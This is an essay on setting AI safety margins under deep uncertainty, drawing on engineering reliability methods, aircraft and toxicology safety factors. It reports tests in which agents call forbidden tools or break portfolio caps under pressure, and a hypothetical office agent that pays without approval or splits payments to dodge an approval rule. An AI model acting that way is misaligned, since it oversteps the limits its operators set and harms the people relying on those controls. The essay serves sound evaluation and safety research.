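# Setting AI Safety Margins When No Probability Distribution Is Known

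## What a safety margin is and what deep uncertainty takes away

A safety margin is the gap between the stress people expect something to face and the stress at which it fails. Engineers build margins into scaffolds, bridges and ropes because loads can be heavier than planned and materials weaker than the tested sample. The idea also applies to artificial intelligence (AI) systems that carry out tasks on their own, where the stress is pressure to misbehave, for example from a deadline, a blocked task or a sales target that can't be met honestly. A developer can test a system under more pressure than it will probably meet in use and see whether it keeps to its rules. How much extra pressure is enough depends on how wrong the developer's estimates might be. Structural engineers can often judge this from measurements of loads and materials, but AI developers have little comparable data.

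### Load, strength, margin and factor

For example, US rules for construction scaffolds require a scaffold to carry its own weight and at least four times its maximum intended load without failing (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014). The maximum intended load is the total of the people, tools, materials and other loads that one can reasonably anticipate on the scaffold at any one time. A scaffold fails if its parts break or separate, or if the load exceeds the ultimate strength.

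Suppose a contractor plans to put 300 kilograms of workers and bricks on a platform. The platform must then hold 1,200 kilograms on top of its own weight. If it holds exactly that, the safety margin is the difference, 900 kilograms, and the safety factor is the ratio, 4. In symbols, with R for strength and S for load:

margin = R − S

factor = R / S

The structure fails when the load exceeds the strength, making the margin negative. The margin and the safety factor can give quite different impressions. A margin of 900 kilograms is generous for a load of 300 kilograms but thin for a load of 30,000 kilograms, where the safety factor is only 1.03.

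The platform holds at any factor above 1, but engineers demand a factor of 4 because of uncertainty. Without uncertainty, according to *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering* (Thoft-Christensen, 2007), a factor only slightly above 1 would do in all circumstances. Part of this uncertainty is physical, since loads and materials vary from case to case. Part is statistical, because engineers estimate that variation from limited samples. The rest comes from the models, which simplify, so an engineer who knew every input exactly would still predict a structure's response imperfectly.

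The scaffold rules also show that the size of a factor depends on what people know about the load. A counterweight on an adjustable suspended scaffold must resist four times the tipping force that arises at the hoist's rated load, or 1.5 times the force at its stall load, whichever is greater. The hoist cannot pull harder than its stall load, the point where the motor stops, so a factor as low as 1.5 over that load can satisfy the rule. Most loads have no such physical limit, and Thoft-Christensen notes that upper limits on individual loads are hard to identify in practice. Regulators therefore restrict the load as well as requiring strength, which keeps the margin in reserve against error. In its guide *Scaffolding eTool*, OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, tells employers never to load a scaffold beyond its maximum intended load, even though it could hold four times as much.

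### Pressure and onset level

For an AI system, the counterpart of load is pressure, meaning anything in a situation that pushes the system towards breaking its rules or acting against its intended values. In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) studied pressure on agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks. They treat pressure as a property of the agent's circumstances, not a psychological state. The sources they study are scarce resources, obstacles such as tools that keep failing, and social inducements such as a pleading user. In one of their set-ups, a policy forbids flights, but only a flight would meet the user's deadline. They exclude pressure that a tester simply writes into the prompt. The definition above includes it, because a threatening message pushes on an agent regardless of who wrote it.

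A kind of pressure is defined by its source, such as a deadline or a threat of replacement. Each kind can vary in intensity. For example, a deadline may be a week or an hour away. The onset level, which corresponds to strength, is the intensity at which unacceptable behaviour begins.

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) comes close to measuring one. The agent receives a task and two tools that would each complete it, one safe and one that its instructions forbid. The safe tool always returns an error. The agent then receives up to twelve messages of increasing intensity, from senders of increasing authority. The messages apply one of six kinds of pressure, among them lack of time, lack of resources and self-preservation. The run ends when the agent calls the forbidden tool or the messages run out. The step at which the agent calls the forbidden tool serves as an onset level for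 that task and that kind of pressure. If the agent never calls it, the onset lies beyond the strongest message. Twelve messages in rising order do not yet form a scale with equal steps, and whether pressure has a scale at all remains open.

Strength and onset level both describe dispositions, meaning how a thing tends to act in given circumstances, whether or not those circumstances have arisen. A beam that would break under ten tonnes has that disposition even when it carries no load. If an engineer knows the beam's steel and dimensions, a few numbers are usually enough to describe the disposition. The evidence on AI systems is harder to summarize this way, because the disposition varies with context, from one sample to the next, and between model versions.

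Small changes in context can greatly change a model's behavior. When Sehwag and colleagues gave the forbidden tools harmless-sounding names, the rate at which OpenAI's o4-mini chose them rose from 15.8% to 59.3%, even though the tools' functions and explicit warnings stayed the same. An onset level measured with the alarming names would therefore have been a poor guide to the model's behavior with the harmless-sounding ones.

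The kind of pressure matters too, in ways that are hard to guess. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) tested eight models on 828 economic decisions and found overall violation rates from 8.5% to 40.6%. In one group of cases, the agent managed a portfolio with a cap on the size of a position. When the only pressure was a return target, two models broke the cap in 92% and 94% of their decisions. When a user explicitly asked the agent to break the cap, none of the eight models did. A tester who assumed the explicit request was the heavier pressure, and tested only that, would have passed all eight. *GAIN* (2026), a comparison of people and language models under imperfect rules, reports that an offer of personal gain had opposite effects on the two groups. It roughly doubled the rate at which people deviated from a rule, from 10.9% to 20.1%, but lowered the models'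 rates, to between 0.6% and 4.0% for leading ones such as GPT-5.

Samples vary because a language model's output is partly random, so the same prompt can lead to different actions. Ling and colleagues ran each model with three random seeds and found that violation rates within each category were fairly stable, with standard deviations below 4 percentage points. This is somewhat reassuring about averages but less so about margins, because individual runs can differ even when the rate holds steady, and one bad run may be enough to cause the harm.

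Developers also replace and retrain their models. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) examined a training stage that aims to instil good motives before a model's final tuning. It found that small amounts of conflicting data later in training could override those motives. The experiments used three model families and mainly one simple setting, mostly with a single run per condition, so they show that such shifts can happen but provide little evidence of how often. Builders face a milder version of this problem with materials such as concrete. Thoft-Christensen points out that testing such a material can never be fully effective, because its properties may change between sampling and pouring.

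### Risk, ambiguity and deep uncertainty

What people can infer from a safety margin depends on whether they know the distribution of outcomes. The economist Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, reserved the word "risk" for cases where people know this distribution over a group of instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past statistics, as in insurance. He called the other cases "uncertainty" and said they usually arise because the situation is so nearly unique that nobody can form a group of similar cases. A factory that makes thousands of identical hooks is dealing with risk, because it can break a few hundred of them, record the loads that hooks carry in use, and work out what share will fail at a given safety factor.

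Ambiguity lies between these two conditions. The evidence rules out some probability distributions but leaves several, which form the ambiguity set. Suppose the factory has only a few months of records, which might fit a yearly failure rate of one hook in a thousand or one in fifty equally well. The margin then corresponds to a range of failure probabilities, which more data may narrow.

Deep uncertainty goes further. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study of long-term policy, define it as a condition where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of the following:

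- the models that describe how the main driving forces relate to one another
- the probability distributions for the key variables in those models
- how to value the possible outcomes

The item about values bears directly on the onset level because somebody has to decide which behaviour is unacceptable. Two parties who decide this differently will find different onset levels in the same test logs. Ling and colleagues used an AI judge for some categories and compared its verdicts with those of human reviewers. On euphemistic understatement, where an agent describes a bad fact too mildly, the judge matched the reviewers' consensus in only 77.1% of cases and tended to miss violations.

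In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that the central difficulty with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, is that nobody can list all the relevant events. Doctors who worry that a new drug may damage the liver know what liver damage looks like, but not how often it will occur. With frontier AI the possible outcomes are also incompletely known, so the paper argues that the problem goes beyond uncertainty in Knight's sense. It proposes that some teams write detailed accident scenarios while insurers estimate probabilities and losses for each, which would gradually lengthen the list. Lempert and colleagues do not mention an incomplete list of outcomes, but for now it belongs under deep uncertainty, along with unknown models and probabilities.

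Under risk, a safety margin translates into a probability of failure, and under ambiguity, into a range of probabilities. Under deep uncertainty, one can still subtract the load from the strength, but there is no agreed probability of failure for a given margin. If nobody thought to look for a behaviour, one can't calculate even the margin, because the tests haven't shown the level at which the behaviour begins.

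### Two sources of error

A margin can disappear because the pressure rises above what people expected or because the onset level is lower than the tests indicated. These problems call for different remedies. More testing improves knowledge of the system's dispositions, but it doesn't correct a developer's misjudgment of the offices where the system will work. An operator can reduce pressure without changing the system, for instance by letting it report a missed deadline without consequences, much as a site manager keeps excess bricks off a platform.

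Pressure is uncertain first because frontier systems are used in so many ways. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) says that what a frontier system can do depends on context, prompting, the tools it is connected to and its interactions with other systems, and that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature. A scaffold has a stated purpose and a crew of known size, whereas a general-purpose agent may be deployed almost anywhere. Jiang and Tang add that two agents built on the same model can face different pressure, depending on their history and the resources they have left.

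Pressure can also build up over time. Ling and colleagues ran agents with a lasting memory for 30 periods while the performance target rose, and compared them with agents whose target stayed fixed. Some agents that complied at first began committing violations as the target rose. A long history might both add to the pressure and change how an agent responds to it, but the fixed-target runs were just as long, so a difference between the two groups points to the rising target. Outside an experiment, operators usually have no such control and may be unable to tell whether a violation occurred because the pressure went up or because the onset level came down.

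Uncertainty about dispositions includes all the variation described above. No theory predicts an agent's onset level under one kind of pressure from its behaviour under another, and the portfolio cases suggest that guesswork is a poor substitute. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) finds that AI safety, unlike aerospace, lacks base rates, systems that behave the same way over time, and a manageable list of ways to fail. Each gap affects both the pressure and the response to it. Deep uncertainty is therefore normal when setting an AI safety margin, at least for systems with broad uses and serious possible harms. A narrow tool in a closed setting may come closer to ordinary risk.

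### The office agent

In a hypothetical example, an AI agent handles a firm's invoices and correspondence, and one of its rules forbids any payment without a second person's approval. Its developer rates the pressure to break this rule on a scale that starts at 0, meaning no pressure, and has no upper limit. Based on conversations with customers, the developer expects the agent to face pressure of 4, the level at which a supplier wants the money today and the approver is slow to answer.

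In tests, the developer raises the pressure step by step. The agent follows its rules in every run up to level 9. At level 10, where the supplier threatens to stop deliveries, a manager demands results and nobody can reach the approver, the agent starts paying without approval. The onset level is therefore 10, the margin is 10 − 4 = 6, and the factor is 10 / 4 = 2.5.

| | Scaffold | Office agent |
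|---|---|---|
| Expected load or pressure | 300 kg | 4 |
| Strength or onset level | 1,200 kg | 10 |
| Safety margin | 900 kg | 6 |
| Safety factor | 4 | 2.5 |

The testing margin, by contrast, is how far beyond the expected pressure a system must go without failing before people accept it. If the firm required no failures up to pressure 8, the testing margin would be 4, and this agent would pass.

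If the 4 and the 10 were exact, a factor of 2.5 would be far more than the firm needs. But the 4 is based on what a few customers said about their offices, and the 10 on tests of one version of the model under the kinds of pressure the testers happened to try. It is therefore unclear whether 2.5 is enough. The firm can't settle this by comparing 2.5 with the scaffold's higher factor, because regulators chose that factor for planks and steel.

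One way to set a safety margin is a reliability calculation, which assigns probability distributions to the pressure and the onset level and calculates the chance of failure. A conventional safety factor is a ratio that a profession or a regulator has adopted. Info-gap analysis and other robust decision methods are used to find a margin that still holds when the estimates are far off. Precautionary reasoning starts from the severity of the possible harm and uses it to decide what evidence should be required before anyone deploys the agent.

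## Margins calculated from probabilities

For the office agent, a reliability calculation would replace the factor of 2.5 with a probability of failure, which the firm could compare with the risk it is willing to accept. The arithmetic is short, but choosing the distributions is much harder. When the acceptable failure probability is very small, the result depends mostly on values that tests seldom produce.

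### From two distributions to one probability

The Joint Committee on Structural Safety publishes a model code for probabilistic design. The code's *Annex C* divides the calculation into five steps: the engineer defines failure, chooses a period of time, gives each uncertain quantity a probability distribution, computes the failure probability, and checks how much the result changes when the inputs change.

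The office agent fails when it makes a payment without approval. Let S be the pressure in one difficult payment request and R the agent's onset level for that request. Suppose S averages 4 with a standard deviation of 1, and R averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2. The averages come from the developer's interviews and tests, but the standard deviations are assumptions. The margin M = R − S varies from one request to the next, and the agent fails whenever M is zero or less.

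If R and S are independent, the failure probability is an integral:

P(R ≤ S) = ∫ F_R(x) f_S(x) dx

Here f_S(x) is the probability density of the pressure at level x, and F_R(x) is the probability that the onset level is x or lower. The integral multiplies the two at each possible pressure and adds up the products. A pressure of 4 is common but rarely causes failure, because the onset level would have to be three standard deviations below its average, while a pressure of 8 is dangerous but almost never occurs. If both quantities are normally distributed, about three quarters of the failure probability comes from pressures between 4.5 and 6.5, when the pressure is moderately high and the onset level is unusually low.

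Normal distributions also allow a shortcut. The average margin is still 6. The squares of the standard deviations add up when the quantities are uncorrelated, so the standard deviation of the margin is √(2² + 1²) = √5, or about 2.24. Dividing the average margin by its standard deviation gives the reliability index, β:

β = 6 / √5 ≈ 2.68

The average margin is therefore 2.68 standard deviations away from failure. In a normal distribution, about 0.4% of outcomes fall at least that far below the average, so the agent would fail on roughly one in 270 difficult requests.

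The index and the safety factor can rank two agents differently. A second agent with an average onset level of 12 has a higher factor, 3. But if the standard deviation of its onset level is 4, its index is only 8/√17 ≈ 1.94, and it fails in 2.6% of requests. *Design of quasibrittle materials and structures to optimize strength and scaling* (Bažant, 2019) makes a similar point about materials. Designers have tried to maximize average strength, which is a different objective from the failure probability below one in a million per lifetime that bridges and aircraft need.

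A failure probability must also specify the period or number of occasions it covers. Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, calls practically all statements about a structure's reliability meaningless without a specified period. The 0.4% applies to a single request. An office with 100 independent requests a year would have about a 31% chance of at least one unapproved payment in that year.

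The requests may not be independent, though. Thoft-Christensen distinguishes variation among many similar structures from ignorance about one structure, whose strength is fixed but unknown. If the standard deviation of 2 mostly reflects ignorance about a single onset level that every copy of the agent shares, there would most probably be hardly any failures, but there is a small chance that the onset level is about 5 and the agent would fail in one request in six at every customer.

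### How codes turn a target into factors

Somebody still has to decide how small the failure probability should be. JCSS's *Target Reliability* proposes one-year reliability indices from 3.1, a failure probability of about one in a thousand, to 4.7, about one in a million. The lowest applies where failure would do little damage and extra safety is expensive, and the highest where the damage would be large and extra safety is cheap. The committee based these values on cost-benefit analysis of simple example structures. For extreme consequences, it recommends a full analysis of the individual structure, which might show that nobody should build it.

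It also recommends a lower target when the standard deviation of the load or the strength exceeds 40% of the average, because high reliability would then cost too much. This makes economic sense for earthquakes, but applying the same rule to AI agents would give developers a lower target for knowing little about their agents.

Most engineers never compute the integral. They use partial factors, multiplying the loads by one set of numbers and dividing the strengths by another. BSI's *EN 1990:2002* (2002), the British edition of the main European design standard, shows how to derive such factors from a target. For ordinary structures the target index is 3.8 over fifty years, or about 7 failures in 100,000. The code writer looks for a high load and a low strength, called design values, such that any structure that can bear the one with the other meets the target. As a simplification, the standard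 puts the design load 0.7β standard deviations above the average and the design strength 0.8β below it. For the office agent and a target of 3.8, this gives:

design pressure = 4 + 0.7 × 3.8 × 1 = 6.66

design onset level = 10 − 0.8 × 3.8 × 2 = 3.92

The design onset level is lower than the design pressure, so the agent fails the check. To pass with the same spread, it would need an average onset level of 12.74.

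Vrouwenvelder's formulas then convert the design values into factors. Dividing 6.66 by the expected pressure of 4 gives a pressure factor of about 1.67. Codes usually describe a material by the strength that 95% of specimens exceed, which for the improved agent would be 12.74 − 1.64 × 2 = 9.46. Dividing this by 6.66 gives an onset factor of about 1.42. A tester who knows no probability theory could now divide the onset level that 95% of runs exceed by 1.42 and check that the result is at least 1.67 times the expected pressure. Thoft-Christensen explains that codes use several factors instead of one because only separate factors, each tied to its own source of uncertainty, give reasonably consistent reliability across different designs.

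### When only averages and spreads are available

The 0.4% depends on the margin being normally distributed. For other shapes, BSI notes, the index is only a conventional measure of reliability. Suppose the developer trusts the averages and standard deviations but has no idea of the shape. Cantelli's inequality, which holds for every distribution with a given average and standard deviation, still limits the failure probability:

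P(M ≤ 0) ≤ 1 / (1 + β²)

For the office agent, β² is 36/5 = 7.2, so the limit is 1/8.2, or about 12%. This is more than thirty times the figure for a normal distribution, and it holds only if pressure and onset level are uncorrelated. If the correlation is unknown too, the worst case is that low onset levels always coincide with high pressure. The standard deviations then add directly to 3, the index falls to 2, and the limit rises to 1/5, or 20%.

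A simple case reaches that limit. In four requests out of five, the pressure is 3.5 and the onset level is 11. In the fifth, both are 6, so the agent breaks its rule in a fifth of all requests. The averages are 4 and 10 and the standard deviations are 1 and 2, as assumed. Such a correlation is plausible, because a long dispute with a supplier might raise the pressure and also lower the agent's onset level.

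All the distributions that share these averages and standard deviations form an ambiguity set, and Cantelli's inequality gives the highest failure probability in the set, 1/(1 + β²). For a target failure probability of one in a million, the index β must therefore be about 1,000, compared with 4.75 for a normal distribution.

| What the developer assumes | Failure probability now | Index for one in a million | Average onset level for one in a million |
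|---|---|---|---|
| Normal margin, no correlation | 0.4% | 4.75 | 14.6 |
| Any shape, no correlation | up to 12% | 1,000 | 2,240 |
| Any shape, any correlation | up to 20% | 1,000 | 3,000 |

No developer could build or test an agent with an onset level of 2,240 when the present agent's is 10, so at this target practically no agent can satisfy the inequality.

Even so, it may not be cautious enough, because it assumes the standard deviations are exact. A tester who tried ten requests in the four-out-of-five case would have an 11% chance of missing the bad kind and so recording no spread.

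### The shape of the tail

Engineers assume a family of distributions to avoid the extreme margins that Cantelli's inequality requires. The table shows how much the choice of family matters when the pressure is fixed at 4 and only the onset level varies, again with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. It compares the normal distribution with two others that engineers use for strength: the lognormal, in which the logarithm of the strength is normally distributed, and the Weibull, which suits objects that fail at their weakest point.

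| Distribution of the onset level | Share between 8 and 12 | Onset level of 4 or lower |
|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | 69% | 3 in a million |
| Normal | 68% | 1,350 in a million |
| Weibull | 68% | 3,200 in a million |

Near the average, the three distributions are almost identical, and a hundred tests would be too few to distinguish 68% from 69%. In the tail, the lognormal and the Weibull differ by a factor of about a thousand. More data of the same kind would make the estimates of the average and the spread more precise, but the failure probability would still depend on which family the developer picked.

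JCSS warns in its *Annex C* that results can be very sensitive to the tail, which depends mainly on the type of distribution. If several types fit the data equally well, it recommends the one that gives the lowest reliability. Here that is the Weibull, which gives a failure probability of about 1 in 300. The advice is sensible, but it protects only against the types of distribution that the analyst tried.

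BSI's tables for small samples have a similar gap. When engineers don't know the spread in advance and have only four tests, they must set the design strength 11.4 estimated standard deviations below the average. The figure falls to 4.5 with ten tests and 3.4 with thirty. The extra margin for not knowing the spread shrinks quickly as tests are added, but the tables always assume a normal distribution.

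For materials, physics can help in choosing a distribution. Bažant (2018) estimates that the distance from the average to the one-in-a-million tail differs by a factor of about two between the normal and Weibull distributions. Concrete can lie anywhere between the two. He argues that extrapolating that far requires a model of how the material fails. There is no established theory of this kind for AI agents, so a developer has no good reason to prefer one row of the table to another.

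Deliberate pressure is also harder to assign probabilities to. Vrouwenvelder excludes vandalism and terrorist attacks from the analysis as extremely hard to model, because the attacker generally aims for a load above the resistance. Similarly, a fraudster who wants an unapproved payment might try a deadline, then a threat, and continue until something works. The pressure would then depend on the agent's onset level, so records from ordinary offices would be a poor guide to how much pressure the agent would face.

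### What the calculation is good for

Despite these problems, reliability methods are useful for ranking safety measures. The table shows what three changes would do for the office agent.

| Change | Index | Failure probability if normal | Cantelli limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.68 | 0.37% | 12% |
| Remove all uncertainty about the pressure | 3.00 | 0.13% | 10% |
| Lower the average pressure from 4 to 3 | 3.13 | 0.09% | 9% |
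| Halve the standard deviation of the onset level | 4.24 | 0.001% | 5% |

A more consistent agent helps most by far, and perfect knowledge of the customers' offices helps least. The order is the same in both columns because both depend only on the index. The index could still be misleading for a measure that acts only on rare extremes, such as an automatic pause when a supplier makes threats, because such a measure might hardly change the standard deviation.

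Köhler (2020), in *Reliability requirements for structural engineering decision making*, gives a more general reason to trust comparisons over absolute values. The most economical design depends on how much each extra investment lowers the failure probability, not on the absolute level of that probability. An engineer can even leave gross human error out of the calculation, provided the design has little effect on how often such errors cause a collapse. Köhler therefore treats calculated risk as a comparative measure that belongs to the analysis, not as a property of the structure.

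The calculation's assumptions are also explicit. Anyone who doubts the 0.4% can question the normal shape, the standard deviation of 2 or the zero correlation, and recalculate. Conventional design rules can be harder to inspect. Xu, Zhao and colleagues complain that design equations for shear in reinforced concrete beams lie 25% to 40% below the average of the test data, while the codes don't state the size of this gap.

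Safety factors can also waste material. Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen (2023), in *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes*, checked 810 design situations under the existing European factors, 1.35 for permanent loads and 1.5 for variable ones. The average reliability index was 3.74, close to the target of 3.8, but individual values ran from 2.4 to 4.5. These correspond to failure probabilities from about 8 in a thousand to 3 in a million, so some structures contain far more material than the target requires. Using separate factors for wind, snow and the load from people and furniture roughly halved the scatter.

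Adding up worst cases can be wasteful too. Thoft-Christensen considers a column under six floors, each at its maximum load 1% of the time. If the loads are independent, the chance that all six reach their maximum together within fifty years is about one in a million, so designing for that case would be irrational. The office agent's failure at level 10 also required several pressures at once. But a supplier's threat to stop deliveries is likely to make the manager more demanding, so the developer can't assume the pressures are independent and dismiss the combination.

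The main objection is that the probabilities in structural codes are partly notional. BSI's standard says that they need not match actual failure rates, and that actual failures depend heavily on human error, which the factors leave out. Most of the standard's factors come from long building tradition, not statistics. JCSS's *Reliability* tells engineers to use standardized types of distribution, so two engineers may agree on a failure probability largely because they assumed the same type. The National Academies' *Risk-Informed Approaches to Safety Regulation* describes the targets for high-consequence events as somewhat arbitrary judgments. *A consistent approach to the calibration of partial factors* (Formichi, Landi and Croce, 2025) reports that targets for the new European codes are still being discussed.

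In construction this does limited harm, because people can compare the whole system with a long record of standing buildings. Some European countries use options in the code whose reliability indices average about 3.5, and Köhler and colleagues know of no evidence that these have led to more failures. A developer who copied the target of 3.8 for an AI agent would have no such record to compare it with.

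### Supplying a subjective distribution

Defenders of the Bayesian approach, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief, reply that missing data is no reason to give up probabilities. JCSS concedes in the introduction to its model code that data are often scarce, but points out that this applies equally to traditional design rules. JCSS's *Annex D* adds that judgment is inevitable and that a Bayesian analysis makes it explicit. If engineers can't decide between several distributions, they can give each a weight and average the results. New data then change the weights. On this view, a developer can always supply a distribution for the onset level, however little testing has been done.

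However, the distribution's usefulness depends on the target failure probability. Suppose the developer is 99% confident that the onset level is lognormal and gives the Weibull the remaining 1%. With the pressure fixed at 4, the averaged failure probability is about 35 in a million, and more than nine tenths of it comes from the Weibull. A colleague who gives the Weibull 20% gets about 630 in a million. Both have followed the rules of probability, and tests near the average onset level give no reason to prefer either choice of weights. At failure probabilities this small, the result reflects little more than the developer's initial guess about the distribution's shape.

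JCSS says that determining the type of distribution would take an unrealistic amount of data, so it wants the types standardized. Most of its distributions ignore at least part of this uncertainty. That may be a reasonable compromise for buildings, but it means that even structural engineers don't do the full averaging that the Bayesian reply relies on.

Some philosophical arguments also hold that a rational person must have precise probabilities. One is the Dutch book argument, according to which someone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Bradley, in a thesis on scientific uncertainty and decision-making, criticizes this and related arguments and prefers to represent belief by a set of probability distributions. This alternative has a drawback too, since Bradley concludes that decisions under such severe uncertainty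 are inevitably difficult. But even if the Dutch book argument succeeds, it shows only that degrees of belief must be consistent, and the developer and the colleague are both consistent even though their answers differ by a factor of 18.

JCSS claims only that careful engineers' probabilities should be right on average over many decisions, not that each one is precise. Even this requires that the engineers' intuitions are not systematically too optimistic or too pessimistic. Agreement with common practice serves as the check. For AI agents there is hardly any common practice to compare with, and a developer who wants to release a product has an obvious reason to be optimistic.

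The Bayesian reply is right that a firm which accepts a factor of 2.5 without any calculation has also implicitly judged the chance of failure. Subjective distributions are good enough for comparing safety measures, and for failure probabilities of a few percent, which the firm could correct after a few hundred requests if they were badly wrong. The reply is less convincing for a subjective figure of one in a million, because the firm has to decide long before it has enough data to correct that figure.

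## Safety factors set by convention, in engineering and in AI policy

Engineers built things long before anyone could calculate a failure probability, by agreeing on safety factors. Builders have added spare strength since antiquity, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safety Factors*, and the earliest known explicit factors date from the 1860s. A conventional factor requires no probability distribution. If AI developers had such a convention, the office agent's 2.5 would either pass or fail. Whether they could have one depends on how engineers set the existing factors.

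### How the aircraft factor became 1.5

US airworthiness rules require an aircraft's structure to bear 1.5 times its limit load, which is roughly the highest load designers expect in service. The structure must not suffer harmful lasting deformation at loads up to the limit load. Between that load and 1.5 times it, some damage is acceptable as long as the structure does not fail.

*The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft* traces the 1.5 factor of safety to the US military. In the early 1920s the factor was nominally 2.0, and nobody could yet predict the loads on a wing accurately. The Air Corps adopted 1.5 in 1930, at first only for loads on the tail, and made it a formal design requirement in 1934. By then, aircraft whose designs implied a factor of 1.5 were already flying safely, so the requirement matched existing practice. It also replaced separate load factors for each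 type of aircraft, so that the Air Corps could hold all types to the same standard. Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, who wrote the paper, find no single origin for the value and compare it to the rules of baseball.

Aircraft safety factors were kept low to save weight. *Flight Load Factors* (1941), a US Civil Aeronautics Authority report for pilots, pointed out that extra structure takes the place of payload, and raised the question of the minimum load factor consistent with safety. In Britain, Montagnon (1944), in *The case for factors of safety of 1.5 instead of 2.0*, proposed the lower factor for all strength requirements. He also proposed redrawing the flight envelope, the range of flight conditions that designers plan for, to match practical results more closely. The second proposal supports the first, because a smaller factor is easier to defend when the load estimate has improved.

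Some loads exceed even 1.5 times the limit. In 1966 a Boeing 707 broke up near Gotemba in Japan after a gust far above its design limit, and in 1991 a Boeing 767 broke up over Thailand when a thrust reverser deployed in flight. A Boeing 747 survived forces of up to 5g in 1985, when it fell 30,000 feet in under two and a half minutes before the captain regained control. According to Zipay and colleagues, a lower factor would leave aircraft unprotected in more such cases, while the existing one gives some protection without making them prohibitively heavy. The convention therefore includes a judgment about which accidents are too rare to design for.

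An AI developer can't simply borrow the aircraft factor of 1.5, because it applies to the limit load rather than the ordinary load. One criterion for spacecraft sets the limit three standard deviations above the average. The office agent's expected pressure is 4, and the reliability calculation assumed a standard deviation of 1, so its limit pressure would be 7. The agent passes if the factor is applied to the expected pressure, since 1.5 times 4 is 6 and its onset level is 10, but it fails if the factor is applied to the limit pressure, which gives 10.5.

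### The hundredfold factor in toxicology

Toxicologists use their factor in the opposite direction, starting from the strength to calculate the permitted load. They find the highest dose at which test animals show no observable harm and divide it by 100. If rats tolerate 50 milligrams of an additive per kilogram of body weight each day, people may consume 0.5 milligrams per kilogram each day. The equivalent for the office agent would be to divide the highest pressure level without any failures, 9, by an agreed factor and keep the pressure in the office below the result. A factor of 2 would give a limit of 4.5, while a factor of 100 would give 0.09, which permits practically no pressure.

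Lehman and Fitzhugh of the US Food and Drug Administration proposed the safety factor of 100. *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment* (2013) recounts that they chose it arbitrarily, to cover differences between animals and people, differences among people, and possible interactions between the many chemicals in food. In 1957 an international expert committee endorsed the number "in the absence of any evidence to the contrary". The committee's reasons included the difficulty of estimating how much people consume.

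The number stayed the same while its justification changed. Between the 1970s and the early 1980s, toxicologists came to explain the factor of 100 as 10 for differences between species times 10 for differences among people, which left no allowance for interactions between chemicals. A 1981 meeting on pesticide residues defended ignoring interactions on the grounds that the possible combinations were unlimited and the data scarce. The toxicologist Renwick later divided each 10 into 4 for how the body processes a chemical and 2.5 for how sensitive it is to the effect. He conceded that the limited data would support a full 10 for differences between species in processing alone. But the smaller values kept the total at 100, which "would not require a cataclysmic re-evaluation of all possible toxicants".

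Nobody can say how much protection the factor of 100 gives. Experts generally aim for at most one to ten extra cases per million people, but the review concludes that it is impossible to tell whether the permitted doses achieve this. Long use has provided much better evidence for the aircraft factor of 1.5, because an aircraft that breaks up leaves wreckage and prompts an investigation, while investigators may never trace a slight rise in a common disease to a food additive.

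Under the hundredfold factor, poor testing can also lead to a higher permitted dose. If a dose harms 5% of animals, a study with ten animals has a 60% chance of seeing no harm, compared with 8% for a study with fifty. Small studies therefore tend to find higher "harmless" doses, and dividing by 100 carries the error into the permitted dose. A developer who tried only a few situations at each level of pressure would overestimate the onset level in the same way. Regulators partly correct for this by applying further factors to weak or short studies, although the combined factor is generally no more than 1,000, according to EXTOXNET's *Dose-Response Assessment*, a university guide. Another remedy is to replace the highest harmless dose with a cautious statistical estimate of the dose that causes a chosen small effect, so that better data can raise the permitted dose.

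### What a factor is meant to absorb

*Safety Factors* lists five things that a factor in modern engineering compensates for. Each has a counterpart in the office agent.

| What the factor should absorb | Possible example for the office agent |
|---|---|
| Higher loads than foreseen | Suppliers press harder than customers described |
| Worse material than foreseen | The agent's onset level is lower than the tests showed |
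| Imperfect theory of a known failure mechanism | A threat and a deadline together have more effect than the testers assumed |
| Unknown failure mechanisms | The agent splits a large payment into small ones to avoid the approval rule |
| Human error in design or calculation | The test software records some failures as passes |

In a reliability calculation, engineers can at least try to assign distributions to the loads and the material. The other three are harder to treat this way, and they are much of the reason to use a safety factor that doesn't depend on a model.

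Practitioners disagree about what a safety factor covers. Zipay and colleagues say the aircraft factor covers only loads above the limit load, deflections beyond those at the limit load, and parts that are within tolerance but thinner than the analysis assumed. They say it doesn't cover mistakes in the analysis, poor design, variation in materials or manufacturing faults. They regard it as luck if the spare strength saves an aircraft with a misdrilled hole.

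This strictness is justified because an engineer can use the same reserve only once. Suppose a wing can bear 1.5 times its limit load. It can survive a gust that loads it to 30% above the limit. It can also survive a manufacturing fault that reduces its strength by 20%, since it can still bear 1.2 times the limit load. But if the faulty wing meets the gust, it breaks. An engineer who relies on the safety factor to excuse the fault therefore gives up the protection against the gust.

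A safety factor helps against an unknown mechanism that moderately lowers the strength, but not against one that bypasses it. If the office agent starts splitting payments at pressure 3, the distance between 4 and 10 provides no protection. Ling and colleagues' portfolio cases show how much can depend on a mechanism the tester didn't have in mind.

The case for safety factors may be weakest on human error. The factors in BSI's standard don't cover it, and *Enhancement of structural safety by safety factors* argues that it causes by far the largest share of structural failures. *Safe Design* lists safety factors as one of several principles, alongside mechanisms such as the safety valve, which shut a device down when something goes wrong. For the office agent, the counterpart could be payment software that refuses any transfer without a second signature, whatever the agent decides. This would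 work even if the onset level were completely wrong.

### Factors and probabilities as complements

Some engineers have wanted to abolish the conventional factor. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* argues that since load and strength both vary, their ratio has a distribution, and a single value of that ratio matters to engineers only because it shows where the distribution lies. On this view, the probability of failure is the only rational measure of safety. *A history of the safety factors* (2011) describes the oddity that bothers such critics, which is that engineers compute loads and stresses to a hundredth of a percent and then add a margin of 50% to 100%. It asks how much of this is science and how much is "black art".

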